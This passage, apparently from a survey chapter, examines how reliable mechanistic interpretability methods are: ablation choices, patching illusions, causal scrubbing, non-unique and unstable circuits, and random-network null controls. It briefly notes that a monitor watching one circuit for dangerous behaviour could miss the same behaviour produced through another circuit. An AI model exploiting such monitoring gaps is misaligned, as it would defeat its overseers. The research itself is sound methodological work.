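The sum runs over the possible answers and is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model. For the Greater-Than task, which is to complete a range of years with a later year, they counted valid answers instead. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with better faithfulness does worse on this second measure.

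Some misranking is to be expected. If the model gives "Mary" 51% and "John" 49%, a circuit that reverses those figures has a divergence of only 0.0008 but gives the wrong answer. If the model gives "Mary" 90% and the circuit gives it 60%, the answer is still right but the divergence is 0.23. Geng and colleagues wanted to know how often this sort of thing leads to a worse choice. These are the shares of candidate pairs that faithfulness misranked:

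| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On the Greater-Than task, choosing between circuits by zero ablation did no better than chance. When the choice was wrong, the chosen circuit gave valid answers 25.5 percentage points less often, on average, than the alternative.

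The problem also affected circuits that four automated search methods found. On the pretrained models, faithfulness under resampling misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. Scoring the circuits by differences in logits or probability did not solve the problem.

To test whether context distortion was responsible, Geng and colleagues chose 100 misranked pairs and restored to both circuits some of the signals they would have received in the intact model. This corrected 96 of the rankings, both on new prompts and on those used to search for a correction. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough.

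The search could try up to 50 sets of signals for each pair, which makes the 96% less impressive. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the restored signals may also have supplied information that the circuits could not have computed themselves. Still, a correction that carries over to new prompts is hard to explain if the missing signals were irrelevant.

More seriously, their measure of which circuit is better also relies on resampling. If ablation distorts the context, it distorts this measure as well. The columns for mean and zero ablation therefore partly show how far those methods disagree with resampling, without establishing which is right. The resampling column is the fairest test, and its losses were usually small, with a median of one percentage point for the four tasks in the table, although the loss was at least five points for 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs. Small differences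 in faithfulness are therefore a poor reason to prefer one circuit to another, especially if the order changes under a different ablation.

Their results also show that a circuit can be minimal, in that every part of it is useful, and still fall far short of reproducing the model's behaviour. The published Docstring circuit matched the model's answers only 34% of the time under resampling, compared with 99% for the IOI circuit.

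### Patches that switch on a dormant route

Researchers often want to patch something smaller than a whole component, such as a single direction in its activations. If *v* is a direction of length 1, *a* is the activation in the run they are copying from and *b* is the activation in the run they are changing, the new activation is

*b + (v·a − v·b) v*

This copies the value along *v* and leaves everything at right angles to it alone. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the output in exactly the expected way even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Their simplest example is a network with one input *x*, three hidden values and one output *y*:

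*h = (x, 0, x)*

*y = 2h₂ + h₃*

The output always equals the input, which passes through *h₃*. The first value also contains the input but is not connected to the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant.

Patching along the direction that mixes *h₁* and *h₂* equally, from a run with *x* = 5 into a run with *x* = 1, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch uses a difference in *h₁*, which has no effect on the output, to switch on *h₂*, which is normally off, so the direction only appears to carry the input to the output.

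An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has plenty of room for this. It has 3,072 neurons but writes a vector of only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so there are at least 2,304 dimensions in which its activations can vary without affecting anything else. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that represents which of the two names in an IOI prompt comes first. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it has the desired effect on the output. They tried it in an MLP layer that Wang and colleagues had found to be unimportant, and in the residual stream just after that layer:

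| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: the same, without the part that later layers ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: the same, without the part that the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

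A fall of more than 100% means the model now prefers the wrong name on average. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects, as expected if the direction is real. In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that does not affect the output by itself. Copying the layer's whole activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name. Makelov and colleagues could even find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

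### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They pointed out that the MLP direction switched only 4.2% of answers, which they would have read as a failure to find anything. They had seen figures of around 85% in other work. But a logit difference can fall by half without changing any answer, for example if the probability of the right name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%.

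Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this. Several components often share a signal, so one that reliably moves the logit difference halfway matters even if it can't switch the answer alone. Wu and colleagues' own experiments support this. They trained directions in the layer that contributes most of the name-position signal. A direction in any single attention head switched no answers, one in two heads together switched less than 20%, and one in the layer's combined attention output switched about 48%. Counting switched answers would have helped researchers avoid a false finding in the MLP, but they would also have overlooked heads that matter.

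Wu and colleagues also argued that the test for an illusion rejects good directions. In the small network, they removed from *h₃* the part that doesn't affect the output and calculated that patching along the remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5. But this calculation uses a shortened vector, while Makelov and colleagues define patching with directions of length 1. Wu and colleagues say that restoring the length would make the discrepancy larger, but in this example it brings the output back to 5.

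The test doesn't work in the small network, but for another reason. Only one direction affects that network's output, and the good and suspicious directions both reduce to it, so both pass. Makelov and colleagues concede that their labels for this network are somewhat artificial, because describing the hidden values with different axes can make the suspicious direction look like the normal route. The test is more informative in GPT-2's MLP, where hundreds of dimensions affect the output.

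The reply is more convincing when it argues that activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so a direction isn't suspect just because part of it has no effect. Patching the whole component is therefore a better check. If the MLP normally supplied the name's position, copying everything in it should have worked at least as well as copying one direction. The layer could still contain two routes that normally cancel each other out, but Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely because they expect to find similar directions in nearly every MLP layer between two components that communicate.

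### Where a fact is stored and where it can be edited

The same mechanism may explain a puzzle about editing facts. In 2022 Meng and colleagues used patching to locate the layers in which a GPT-2 model recalls facts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". They then developed ROME, which makes a small change to an MLP layer's weights so that the model gives a different answer, such as "Rome". A successful edit does not necessarily mean that the fact was stored in that layer.

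Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the edits also worked in layers where the fact was supposedly not stored. Makelov and colleagues' explanation starts from the form of the edit. If *W* is the layer's matrix of output weights and *x* the activation it multiplies, ROME replaces *W* with *W + abᵀ*, which adds

*(b·x) a*

to the layer's output. For this to work, *b* has to respond to the Eiffel Tower and *a* has to push the model towards "Rome". A layer can offer both even if it plays no part in recalling the fact.

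ROME edits in many middle layers of GPT-2 XL closely resembled changes along a single direction of the kind that can switch on a dormant route. Removing the part of the direction that the original output weights map to zero nearly eliminated the effect, with every score below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means the model is certain of the new answer.

In a separate experiment, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to train directions that made a model recall one fact in place of another. Wu and colleagues objected that each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so it might not work for others. The objection is fair if the directions are taken as evidence of how the model represents facts in general, but it is weaker against the comparison with ROME, which also makes a separate edit for each fact.

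Hase's finding means that a successful edit is poor evidence of where a fact is stored. An edit can override an answer at many points between where the model reads the subject and where it produces the output, regardless of where the original answer came from. The finding does not prove that Meng and colleagues located the facts incorrectly. Makelov and colleagues also cite studies in which editing one fact often failed to change others that follow from it, as one would expect if the edit overrides an answer without changing the underlying knowledge.

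### Causal scrubbing, step by step

Most of these experiments test one component or one circuit at a time. Redwood Research developed causal scrubbing to test a whole explanation at once, including its account of what each part computes. The idea is to replace activations in every way that should make no difference if the explanation is right.

Suppose a network receives three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3. A researcher thinks that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the results, and C is irrelevant. Causal scrubbing tests this as follows:

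1. Choose a reference input, say (5, 6, 7), and start at the output.
2. For each component in the explanation, find another input on which it should compute the same result. For A, the input (8, 0, 4) will do, because 8 is also greater than 3.
3. Work backwards through the network, choosing new inputs in the same way for the components that feed into this one.
4. Give every component or connection outside the explanation its value on a random input. Here that includes C, and also anything A receives from the second and third numbers.
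5. Run the network with all these replacements, and repeat with many reference inputs.
6. Compare the average performance with that of the intact network.

If A only checks whether the first number is greater than 3, it shouldn't matter that its activation comes from an input beginning with 8. An ordinary faithfulness test keeps A intact, so it would not check this.

Redwood Research tried the method on a three-layer transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. According to the explanation they tested, two heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing ones. A third head checks that no closing bracket comes too early. The explanation can also include claims about where these heads get their information. It recovered 88% of the network's performance when it included those claims for the first two heads, 84% when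 it included them for the third head instead, and 72% when it included them for all three.

Summarizing the 72% result as "72% explained" would be misleading. The 100% mark is the intact network's loss of 0.0003, and the 0% mark is its loss of 4.30 when the correct answers are shuffled, so recovering 72% means a loss of about 1.2. Since 26% of the strings were balanced, giving every string a 26% chance of being balanced would produce a loss of only about 0.57. The scrubbed network did worse because it was often confidently wrong, though it may still have preserved a good deal of information.

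### What it found about induction heads

Researchers had a simple account of how induction heads continue a pattern such as AB…A. A head in the first layer marks B as the token that came after A. At the second A, an induction head in the second layer attends to the marked B and copies it.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests this account in a two-layer model without MLPs. On text where induction was likely to help, the model's loss was 0.160. It rose to 0.213 when the researchers replaced the induction heads' outputs with those from other text. They measured how much of this 0.053 difference each explanation recovered.

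The simple account as a whole recovered 35%. Tested separately, its claim about what the heads copy recovered 90%, and its claim about how earlier tokens are marked recovered 79%. The weakest claim, at 51%, was that what an induction head looks for depends only on the current token.

The researchers then revised the account in stages. Accounting for the other first-layer heads' average attention to the current and previous tokens raised the figure to 62%. Letting the induction heads match up to three consecutive tokens raised it to 76%. Some first-layer heads also attend to earlier copies of the current token, and leaving those heads and the previous-token head untouched raised it to 91%. But this version explained little of what the untouched heads did, so the researchers preferred a more specific one that recovered 86%.

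The original account had some basis but left out much of what the induction heads rely on. The method was useful here because the low scores helped the researchers find what was missing. Ablating the heads would have shown that they matter, but not what the account had left out.

### How far to trust a scrubbing score

A high score doesn't guarantee that an explanation is right. If two properties always occur together in the data, causal scrubbing can't show which one a component detects. An explanation can also score too high by leaving out components that work against the behaviour, such as the two IOI heads that make the model less likely to output the correct name. Redwood Research suggests letting a critic add details to an explanation to see whether its score falls.

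Low scores are also hard to interpret. The full bracket explanation combines activations from up to 51 different inputs in a single run, so the network's components receive combinations that would never occur naturally. The kind of context distortion that Geng and colleagues describe could therefore lower the score of a nearly correct explanation. A few months after publication, one of the researchers wrote that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret the numbers.

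The IOI circuit also did poorly under causal scrubbing, though Variengien left the MLP layers intact when testing it. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, later called the IOI results "mediocre". He came to doubt that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy examples and, like Nanda, would rather judge methods by practical tasks.

Other researchers had better results on small models. One reported that an existing explanation of how a toy network does modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock) held up quite well under causal scrubbing. So an explanation can pass the test, and the test's strictness alone can't explain the poor scores for larger models.

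## Whether a different circuit would fit as well

The fifth premise is that no other explanation fits the evidence equally well. A circuit can pass the tests in the previous section even if other circuits would pass them too. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data, under stated assumptions, allow only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to interpretability in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, which defines an explanation as identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard of validity.

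They count two explanations as rivals only if both explain the same behaviour, use the same kind of simplification, and still disagree. A detailed account and a summary of it are therefore not rivals. The disagreement can be about which algorithm the network follows or where in the network it sits.

### Every explanation of a very small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It was small enough that they could test every possible circuit. For each one, they removed all the neurons and connections outside it and checked whether the remainder still computed XOR. They found 85 circuits that did so without error.

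They then interpreted each circuit as a set of logic gates. An interpretation assigns a gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron, and it is valid if each neuron's activations always match its gate's output. The perfect circuits had an average of 536 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that carry them out:

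*(A or B) and not (A and B)*

*(A and not B) or (B and not A)*

Both algorithms give the same answers but use different intermediate steps. The researchers tested them with causal abstraction, swapping activations between runs. They found 159 ways to match an algorithm to the network's neurons with every prediction correct, including at least one for each algorithm.

When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

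These counts overstate the number of different mechanisms, since two circuits count separately even if they differ by a single connection. The circuit test also checks only whether a circuit works by itself, so it accepts circuits that the intact network may not rely on. A test of completeness would probably exclude some of them. The result for the two algorithms is harder to dismiss, because it comes from interventions in the full network.

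Whether it matters that a different circuit fits equally well depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues accept that an explanation may only need to support good predictions or successful interventions, and then several can coexist. But someone who monitors one circuit for signs of a dangerous behaviour needs to know whether the model could produce that behaviour through another.

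### Rival circuits in language models

Researchers can't test every circuit in a language model, but they can test every subset of a small group of neurons. Yavuz (2026) did this in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, in response to a demonstration by Goodfire. Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but when Goodfire removed 18 selected neurons, it answered "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons did not have this effect. The demonstration shows that the 18 neurons matter, but not whether removing fewer or different neurons would have had the same effect.

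Yavuz studied three smaller models using two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer was the halfway answer ("Simba" in this example). This made the model prefer the halfway answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the activations of random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each switch the preference.

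Such subsets were much more common when the model only weakly preferred the right answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it strongly preferred it (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. This pattern suggests that the subsets are not rival mechanisms. The neurons' effects roughly add up, so each neuron pushes the model a little towards "Simba", and any subset with a large enough total push will switch the answer, which takes less when the preference is weak. Calling any four of these neurons "the" circuit would be a mistake, but all 12 could still belong to one mechanism.

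Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for alternative circuits by penalising overlap between them. For the same task, they found faithful circuits with very different connections.

Even a circuit for a different task can appear to fit as well. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP layers across five models. Ablating an unrelated task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as ablating the task's own circuit, because the circuits shared most of their MLP layers. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to a task but varied from one example to the next.

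### How circuits vary with the data and the settings

Researchers now usually find circuits with software that estimates how much each connection between components affects the output, averages the estimates over many prompts, and keeps the connections with the largest effects. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats the resulting circuit as a statistical estimate and measures how much it varies.

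They first measured the effects exactly, one prompt at a time, in GPT-2 small. For a typical connection, the standard deviation across prompts was about half the average effect. With a fast approximation that researchers often use instead, it was often larger than the average. They then drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit in each. To compare two circuits, they used the Jaccard index:

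*J = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit*

The overlap score is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. Across three models and three tasks, the average was 0.56. Two circuits with 100 connections each would have that score if they shared 72. The score was about 0.8 when the researchers generated new prompts or paraphrased the old ones.

Changing the settings had larger effects. On the Greater-Than task in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, one group of settings gave a circuit with 28 connections and another gave a circuit with 10. The two circuits shared only three connections, but one's output differed from the full model's on 19% of prompts and the other's on 20%, so by this measure they fit about equally well. Some circuits for IOI in the same model overlapped just as little, but their outputs differed from the model's on about 69% of prompts.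 These circuits are not evidence against the fifth premise, because they don't fit the model.

Méloux and colleagues distinguish unstable circuits from unidentifiable ones. More data or better approximations might reduce instability, but if an explanation is unidentifiable, several candidates will remain however much data researchers collect. They suggest reporting the average overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets, and tentatively propose 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

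### How the comparison rule changes the overlap

An overlap score also depends on how researchers compare the circuits. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step in short logical proofs. They compared a normal model with a sparse one, in which training held 75% of the weights at zero. For each model, they counted how many of a circuit's connections pass through each attention head, listed the ten heads with the most connections, and measured how much the lists overlapped.

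On problems that both models solved, the average overlap was 0.67, or about eight heads in common out of ten. But many heads had the same count, and the software broke ties by taking heads in numerical order, which favoured the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, without changing the circuits or the counts, the overlap fell to 0.03, or less than one shared head on average.

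They also compared groups of connections instead of heads and found an overlap of 0.163, hardly more than the 0.155 they got by sampling groups at random in proportion to their scores. Repeated searches in one model gave a much higher overlap, about 0.8, but the random baseline there was also above 0.75, so an overlap score means little without such a baseline.

Other results were more stable. When Sheng and Fu ranked training conditions by the size of the resulting circuits, the order stayed the same whether or not they represented two parts of each attention head separately. They recommend that papers state which circuit they report, how they extracted it, how they broke ties and which random baseline they used.

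### Varying seven choices at once

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked how much a claim about a circuit depends on choices that competent analysts could reasonably make differently. The question comes from the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation, including an account of "the general logic of the AI system". A provider could include a circuit in that account, although the Act does not ask for one. If another analyst with the same model and software would have filed a contradictory claim, the filing has little value. There is some time to settle this, because an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest (The National Law Review, July 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

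Mahale registered a plan in advance and used GPT-2 small and the IOI task. Miller and colleagues had already shown that the ablation method affects faithfulness scores. Mahale varied the ablation method and six other choices, taking every option from published software. One of the seven search objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations of settings, or specifications.

A program turned each circuit into a standard claim about where the circuit mainly lies (early, middle or late layers) and how many components it includes (sparse, moderate or distributed). Only 7,561 specifications produced a claim, because no circuit reached the required score for the other 8,279 (52%).

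Mahale measured disagreement by the flip rate, the probability that two specifications chosen at random lead to different claims:

*F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1)*

*N* is the number of specifications, *n* is the number that lead to a particular claim, and the sum runs over all the claims. If three specifications point to early layers and one to late layers, *F* is 1 − (3 × 2)/(4 × 3), or 50%, because three of the six possible pairs disagree.

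In the experiment, 73.2% of pairs disagreed. The most common claim was that the circuit is distributed and lies mainly in early layers (41.1% of specifications). The second most common was that it is sparse and lies mainly in late layers (28.5%). The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its connections.

Mahale also calculated how much disagreement would remain if all analysts made one of the choices in the same way:

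| Choice | Options | Flip rate once fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Metric for scoring circuits | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 7 | 70.1% |
| Objective used in the search | 6 | 70.2% |
| Score a circuit has to reach | 3 | 70.7% |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 4 | 70.9% |
| Wording of the prompts | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

Agreeing on a metric helps most, but well over half of pairs would still disagree.

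The choices that most affect the claim differ from those that most affect the circuit's size. The combination of ablation method and corrupted prompt accounts for 79% of the variation in size, and the metric for less than 1%. This is plausible, because the values that replace the missing activations determine how much damage each missing connection does, and so how many connections a circuit has to keep. The metric probably affects the claims by determining which circuits qualify. Almost every specification produced a claim under comprehensiveness, which measures the harm done by removing the circuit, but 78% produced none under sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone. A regulator who standardised only the ablation method, because circuit size depends on it, would reduce the flip rate by just three percentage points.

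Mahale proposes that a claim should be fit for filing only if enough defensible specifications support it:

*share of specifications behind the commonest claim ≥ 1 − α*

Here *α* is the tolerance for disagreement. Even with a tolerance of 20%, the most common claim would need 80% support, but it had 41.1%. A regulator could apply this rule without deciding which settings are correct. But the rule gives poor settings as much weight as good ones, and a provider could pass by declaring a narrow range of settings. Mahale's requirement to cite a source for each option doesn't fully prevent that.

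### How much of the disagreement is about size

The 73.2% figure combines circuits of very different sizes, from 10 connections to 10,000 of the model's 32,491. All 2,067 of the largest circuits led to the same claim, evidently the most common one, "early layers, distributed". About two thirds of the support for that claim therefore comes from circuits that include almost a third of the model's connections, and these unsurprisingly look different from circuits with 10 connections.

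When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate fell from 73.2% to 27.5%. It was 27.1% when the claim also left out size and named only early, middle or late layers. These lower rates better measure how often analysts would disagree about where in the model the behaviour happens, and they still exceed the 20% limit Mahale had set beforehand. Random sets of connections of the same size had a flip rate of 42.3%, so the search methods do find something consistent.

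These results come from one model and one task. The surviving specifications are also unbalanced, since comprehensiveness accounts for 52% of them instead of a quarter. Mahale planned a replication on another small model, Pythia-160m, but had not run it by August 2026.

### The case for a single mechanism

Circuits with different connections might still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), using a copying task in five Pythia models. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and has to continue with D. They built separate datasets from rarer and more common words and extracted 75 circuits. In the largest model, circuits from different datasets overlapped by an average of only 0.37, but even circuits from the same dataset overlapped by only 0.39.

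If rare and common words needed different mechanisms, connections found only with rare words would help mainly with rare words. The researchers added such connections to a core that all the circuits shared, and they improved accuracy on the other datasets 81–97% as much as on the dataset they came from. In all but the smallest model, connections that appeared in at least three of the five types of dataset recovered almost all the full circuits' accuracy. The researchers also copied activations from a run on rare words into a run on common words, and vice versa. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activations at least 94% of the time.

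To show that their tests could detect two mechanisms where two exist, they trained small transformers to copy a word after one cue and to look up a memorised answer after another. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the two skills relied on different components. In those six, the circuits for the two skills had an overlap of 0.21, and connections specific to one skill gave no benefit on the other. This control makes the main result much more convincing. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement also found that circuits with different connections worked on one another's data.

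Mahale considered the same possibility for IOI and rejected it. If the circuits were interchangeable, they should get the same prompts right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, so they agreed barely more often than expected by chance, given their accuracy.

### What would decide between them

At first sight, the two papers seem to conflict, since the copying circuits agreed on 78–93% of prompts (again leaving out the smallest model) and Mahale's on only 60%. But the copying circuits were also more accurate. Their average accuracy was between 88% and 96%, depending on the model. Two circuits that are each right 88% of the time will agree on

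*0.88² + 0.12² = 79%*

of prompts even if their mistakes are unrelated. At 96% accuracy, the figure is 92%. The agreement that Bayat Makou and colleagues report is therefore about what unrelated mistakes would produce, and it doesn't favour a shared mechanism.

Unrelated mistakes don't show that the mechanisms differ either. Two circuits could have the same working parts but lack different supporting connections, and so fail on different prompts. Mahale's smallest circuits were right only about 51% of the time, so they hardly explain how the model does the task. The stronger evidence for a single mechanism comes from adding connections and swapping activations, but Mahale ran neither test.

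Both papers may also be right about their own task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) looked for separate circuits for different variants of the same task. In all three models, it found pairs of IOI variants where neither variant's circuit explained the model's behaviour on the other. That suggests IOI involves more than one mechanism, whereas literal copying may not.

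To settle the question for IOI, researchers could take same-sized circuits that do the task well from Mahale's grid and evaluate them all with the same ablation method. If one circuit's activations can replace another's and the output changes as expected, the circuits probably represent the names in the same way. A second experiment would remove the connections unique to each circuit from the full model, first separately and then together. If the circuits are separate routes, the model should still do the task when one set of connections is removed but fail when both are. As with the copying task, the researchers would have to show that these tests can distinguish two mechanisms in a model known to have both.

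### Certified circuits

One remedy for unstable circuits is to keep only the parts that recur when the data change. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, developed a version of this with a mathematical guarantee. It can use any automatic search method:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability *p*, and search for a circuit in what remains.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times, with different random deletions.
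3. Include a component or connection if it appears in more than a share *τ* of the circuits, such as 95%.
4. Exclude it if it is absent from more than that share.
5. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the final circuit.

With 99.9% confidence, the decisions to include or exclude a part would stay the same after any *r* changes to the original dataset, where each change adds, removes or replaces one example and

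*r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.*

If *τ* is 0.95 and *p* is 0.6, *r* is 1. Raising *p* to 0.9 increases *r* to 5 but leaves each search with only about a tenth of the data.

On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit had 58% fewer connections than the ordinary one, and both did the task perfectly. The researchers tuned *p* and *τ* for each language task and reported the best result, so other users may see smaller reductions. In an image-recognition network's circuit for digital watches, the method dropped neurons that responded to hands and wrists, which suggests that some of the unstable parts reflected the example pictures rather than the concept.

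The guarantee covers changes to the examples but not to the metric, the ablation method or the search method. In Mahale's grid, the random seed that selected the prompts had almost no effect on the claims, so certification would address one of the smallest sources of disagreement there. Certification also can't rule out a different circuit that is equally stable and accurate. Researchers could extend the voting by certifying a circuit under several metrics and ablation methods and keeping the parts that survive under most of them. Those parts might be too few to perform the task alone, in which case the circuit would depend on the analyst's choices as well as on the model.

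## Whether the method also finds structure in an untrained network

The sixth premise is that the method finds nothing where there is nothing to find. Researchers can test this with a null control, which means running the method on a system that cannot contain what they are looking for. A well-known null control in neuroscience used a dead fish.

### The dead salmon

Functional MRI estimates activity in small blocks of brain tissue, or voxels. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. They found voxels that seemed to respond, using a type of analysis common at the time.

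A typical scan has 130,000 voxels, and the analysis tests each one separately, so noise alone will push some past the threshold. According to Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, Bennett hoped to persuade the minority of researchers who did not correct for the number of tests to do so.

The same thing can happen in a search through autoencoder features. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 features to see which are more active on deceptive text than on honest text, and accepts any result with a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the feature has nothing to do with deception. If none of the features does, the expected number of false finds is

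*1,000 × 0.05 = 50*

The researcher could pick the ten most convincing of these and publish a plausible list of deception features.

Now suppose 100 of the features really do respond to deception and the test catches 80 of them. The other 900 add 45 false finds, so 45 of the 125 accepted features (36%) are wrong. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.00005. This keeps the chance of even one false find below 5%, but it will miss many real features. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false finds. It ranks the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which

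*k-th smallest p-value ≤ (k / m) × 0.05*

and accepts the first *k* features. To accept 80 of the 1,000, the 80th smallest p-value would have to be at most 0.004.

### Comparing with random networks instead of chance

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, which these corrections only partly solve. Its simplest example is BERT with random weights. When this network processes 300 sentences from film reviews, some patterns in its activations correlate with whether the review is positive, and a probe predicts this better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests would probably remove the correlations. The probe's success may be genuine, because a random network still passes on information about which words it received, but it would be a mistake to attribute that success to BERT's training.

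The paper proposes treating explanations as statistical estimates. Researchers would state which questions about the network an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they measure error. They would then report their uncertainty and test the result against stated alternatives, such as the possibility that a random network would score just as well. If they repeat the whole analysis on *B* random networks, the p-value is

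*p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)*

With 100 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. That is low enough to test a single claim at the 0.05 level, but testing 1,000 features separately with a Bonferroni correction would take at least 19,999 random networks. Testing one overall score is more practical, as is comparing the best feature in the trained network with the best feature in each random one.

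The paper applies this test to three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks for each:

| What the probe predicts | Layers that beat guessing | Layers that beat random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive (BERT) | All | None |
| Parts of speech (BERT) | All | Middle layers only |
| Latitude and longitude of places (Pythia-160m) | All | Clearest in the final layers |

The sentiment test may have been too weak to detect a difference, because the probes used an average over all the words and the experiment included only 1,000 sentences. The result therefore doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment.

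For the map coordinates, the researchers kept Pythia's trained embeddings, the vectors that represent input tokens, and randomised the later layers. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. Much of this model's apparent knowledge of geography therefore comes from its embeddings. Because the embeddings were also trained, this control tests only what the later layers add.

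Beating random networks is a minimum requirement, since several incompatible explanations could all do so.

### Saliency maps

Researchers had already used random networks in this way to test saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a network's classification. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) computed these maps for the image-recognition network Inception v3 as they replaced its weights with random ones, one layer at a time, starting from the output.

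Gradient maps, which measure how much a small change in each pixel would change the output, changed as the weights did. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular variant, stayed almost the same even when no trained weights were left, and resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no network. Other methods gave mixed results. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible, but the map no longer matched the original in which pixels counted for or against the classification. Someone looking only at the outline could easily miss this change.

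A second test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels, so the labels had nothing to do with the images' contents. The networks memorised over 95% of the labels, and Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the images.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Bricken and colleagues' control suggested that autoencoders could pass this kind of test, at least on a one-layer model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran such a test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained autoencoders on each model and on several randomised versions of it, had a language model label 100 sampled features from each autoencoder, and tested whether the labels could be used to identify the tokens that activated each feature.

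In many settings, labels for the random models scored about as well as labels for the trained ones. The gap was larger in the smallest models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' result. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred. The random networks therefore seem to score well because the same token always enters the network as the same vector.

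A simple calculation shows how such structure can survive random weights. Suppose the input is *x = Dz*, where *z* lists a few active features and the columns of *D* are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives

*Wx = (WD)z*

The same few features are active, but along new directions, so an autoencoder can still find them. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, but Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that random nonlinear layers can preserve or strengthen this structure.

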